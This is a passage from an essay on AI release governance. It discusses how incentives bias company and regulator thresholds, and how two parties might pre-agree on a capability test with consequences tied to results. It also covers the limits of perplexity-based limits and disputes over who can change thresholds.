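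This matters because evaluators have incentives. At OpenAI, an internal safety group recommends whether to release a model, the company's leaders approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees them. Suppose that a missed danger would be 99 times as bad for society as a false alarm, so that a model should be held back when the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1%. If the company bears all the harm from a delay but only a tenth of the harm from a disaster, its own threshold will be about 9%. A regulator may err the other way. If officials take all the blame for a disaster but only a tenth of the blame for a needless delay, their threshold will be about 0.1%. Centralizers tend to notice the company's bias and decentralizers the regulator's. Researchers could measure both by comparing past decisions with what later testing found.

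### Agreeing on a test without agreeing on the word

Ana and Ben can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on a test, a threshold and a consequence before they see a result. Anthropic built its original policy of 2023 on this principle. If a model exceeded a certain level of capability, the company would adopt stronger safeguards. For a dangerous biological skill, they might attach consequences to the earlier thresholds for a novice trial:

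| Result of a trial with novices | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| At least a threefold gain, with an interval that excludes anything below 1.5 | The developer keeps the weights closed for a year and gives defenders access |
| The trial rules out a gain above 1.5 | The agency must allow release within 30 days |
| Anything else | The developer waits six months while the agency runs a larger trial, and may then publish unless that trial finds a threefold gain |

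Neither Ana nor Ben has to say whether the capability is dangerous. Ana may think a twofold gain is already intolerable, and Ben may think a fourfold gain is worth the benefits. They can sign because each prefers the deal to leaving the decision to the other side.

Their values still matter, though, and many of them are now in the bottom row, which covers unclear results. Hong and colleagues' result would have fallen in that row because its interval was too wide to meet either of the other conditions. With trials of that size, the rule for unclear results will often decide what happens. Ana would like "unclear" to mean closed, while Ben would like it to mean open. The six months are a compromise between them that no experiment could have produced.

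Neutral tests also tend to be less relevant. In late November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed shared capability limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Measuring perplexity involves almost no value judgement, but it is a poor guide to whether a model can help someone make a weapon. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, which come from its internal code. A trial with novices comes much closer to measuring what people fear, but running and interpreting it takes more judgement.

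Tests also go out of date. Anthropic has moved away from fixed lists, partly because it can't yet say in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It now asks developers for a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk, and concedes that people may differ widely about what counts as good risk assessment. This is more flexible than Ana and Ben's table, but it again depends on the contested judgement.

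Whoever can change the threshold also has a lot of influence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising its framework as Astra neared the Critical level. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far, so this may be ordinary maintenance, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is. Ana and Ben could agree that a new threshold applies only to models whose testing hasn't begun, and that each side chooses one of the people who score the borderline runs.
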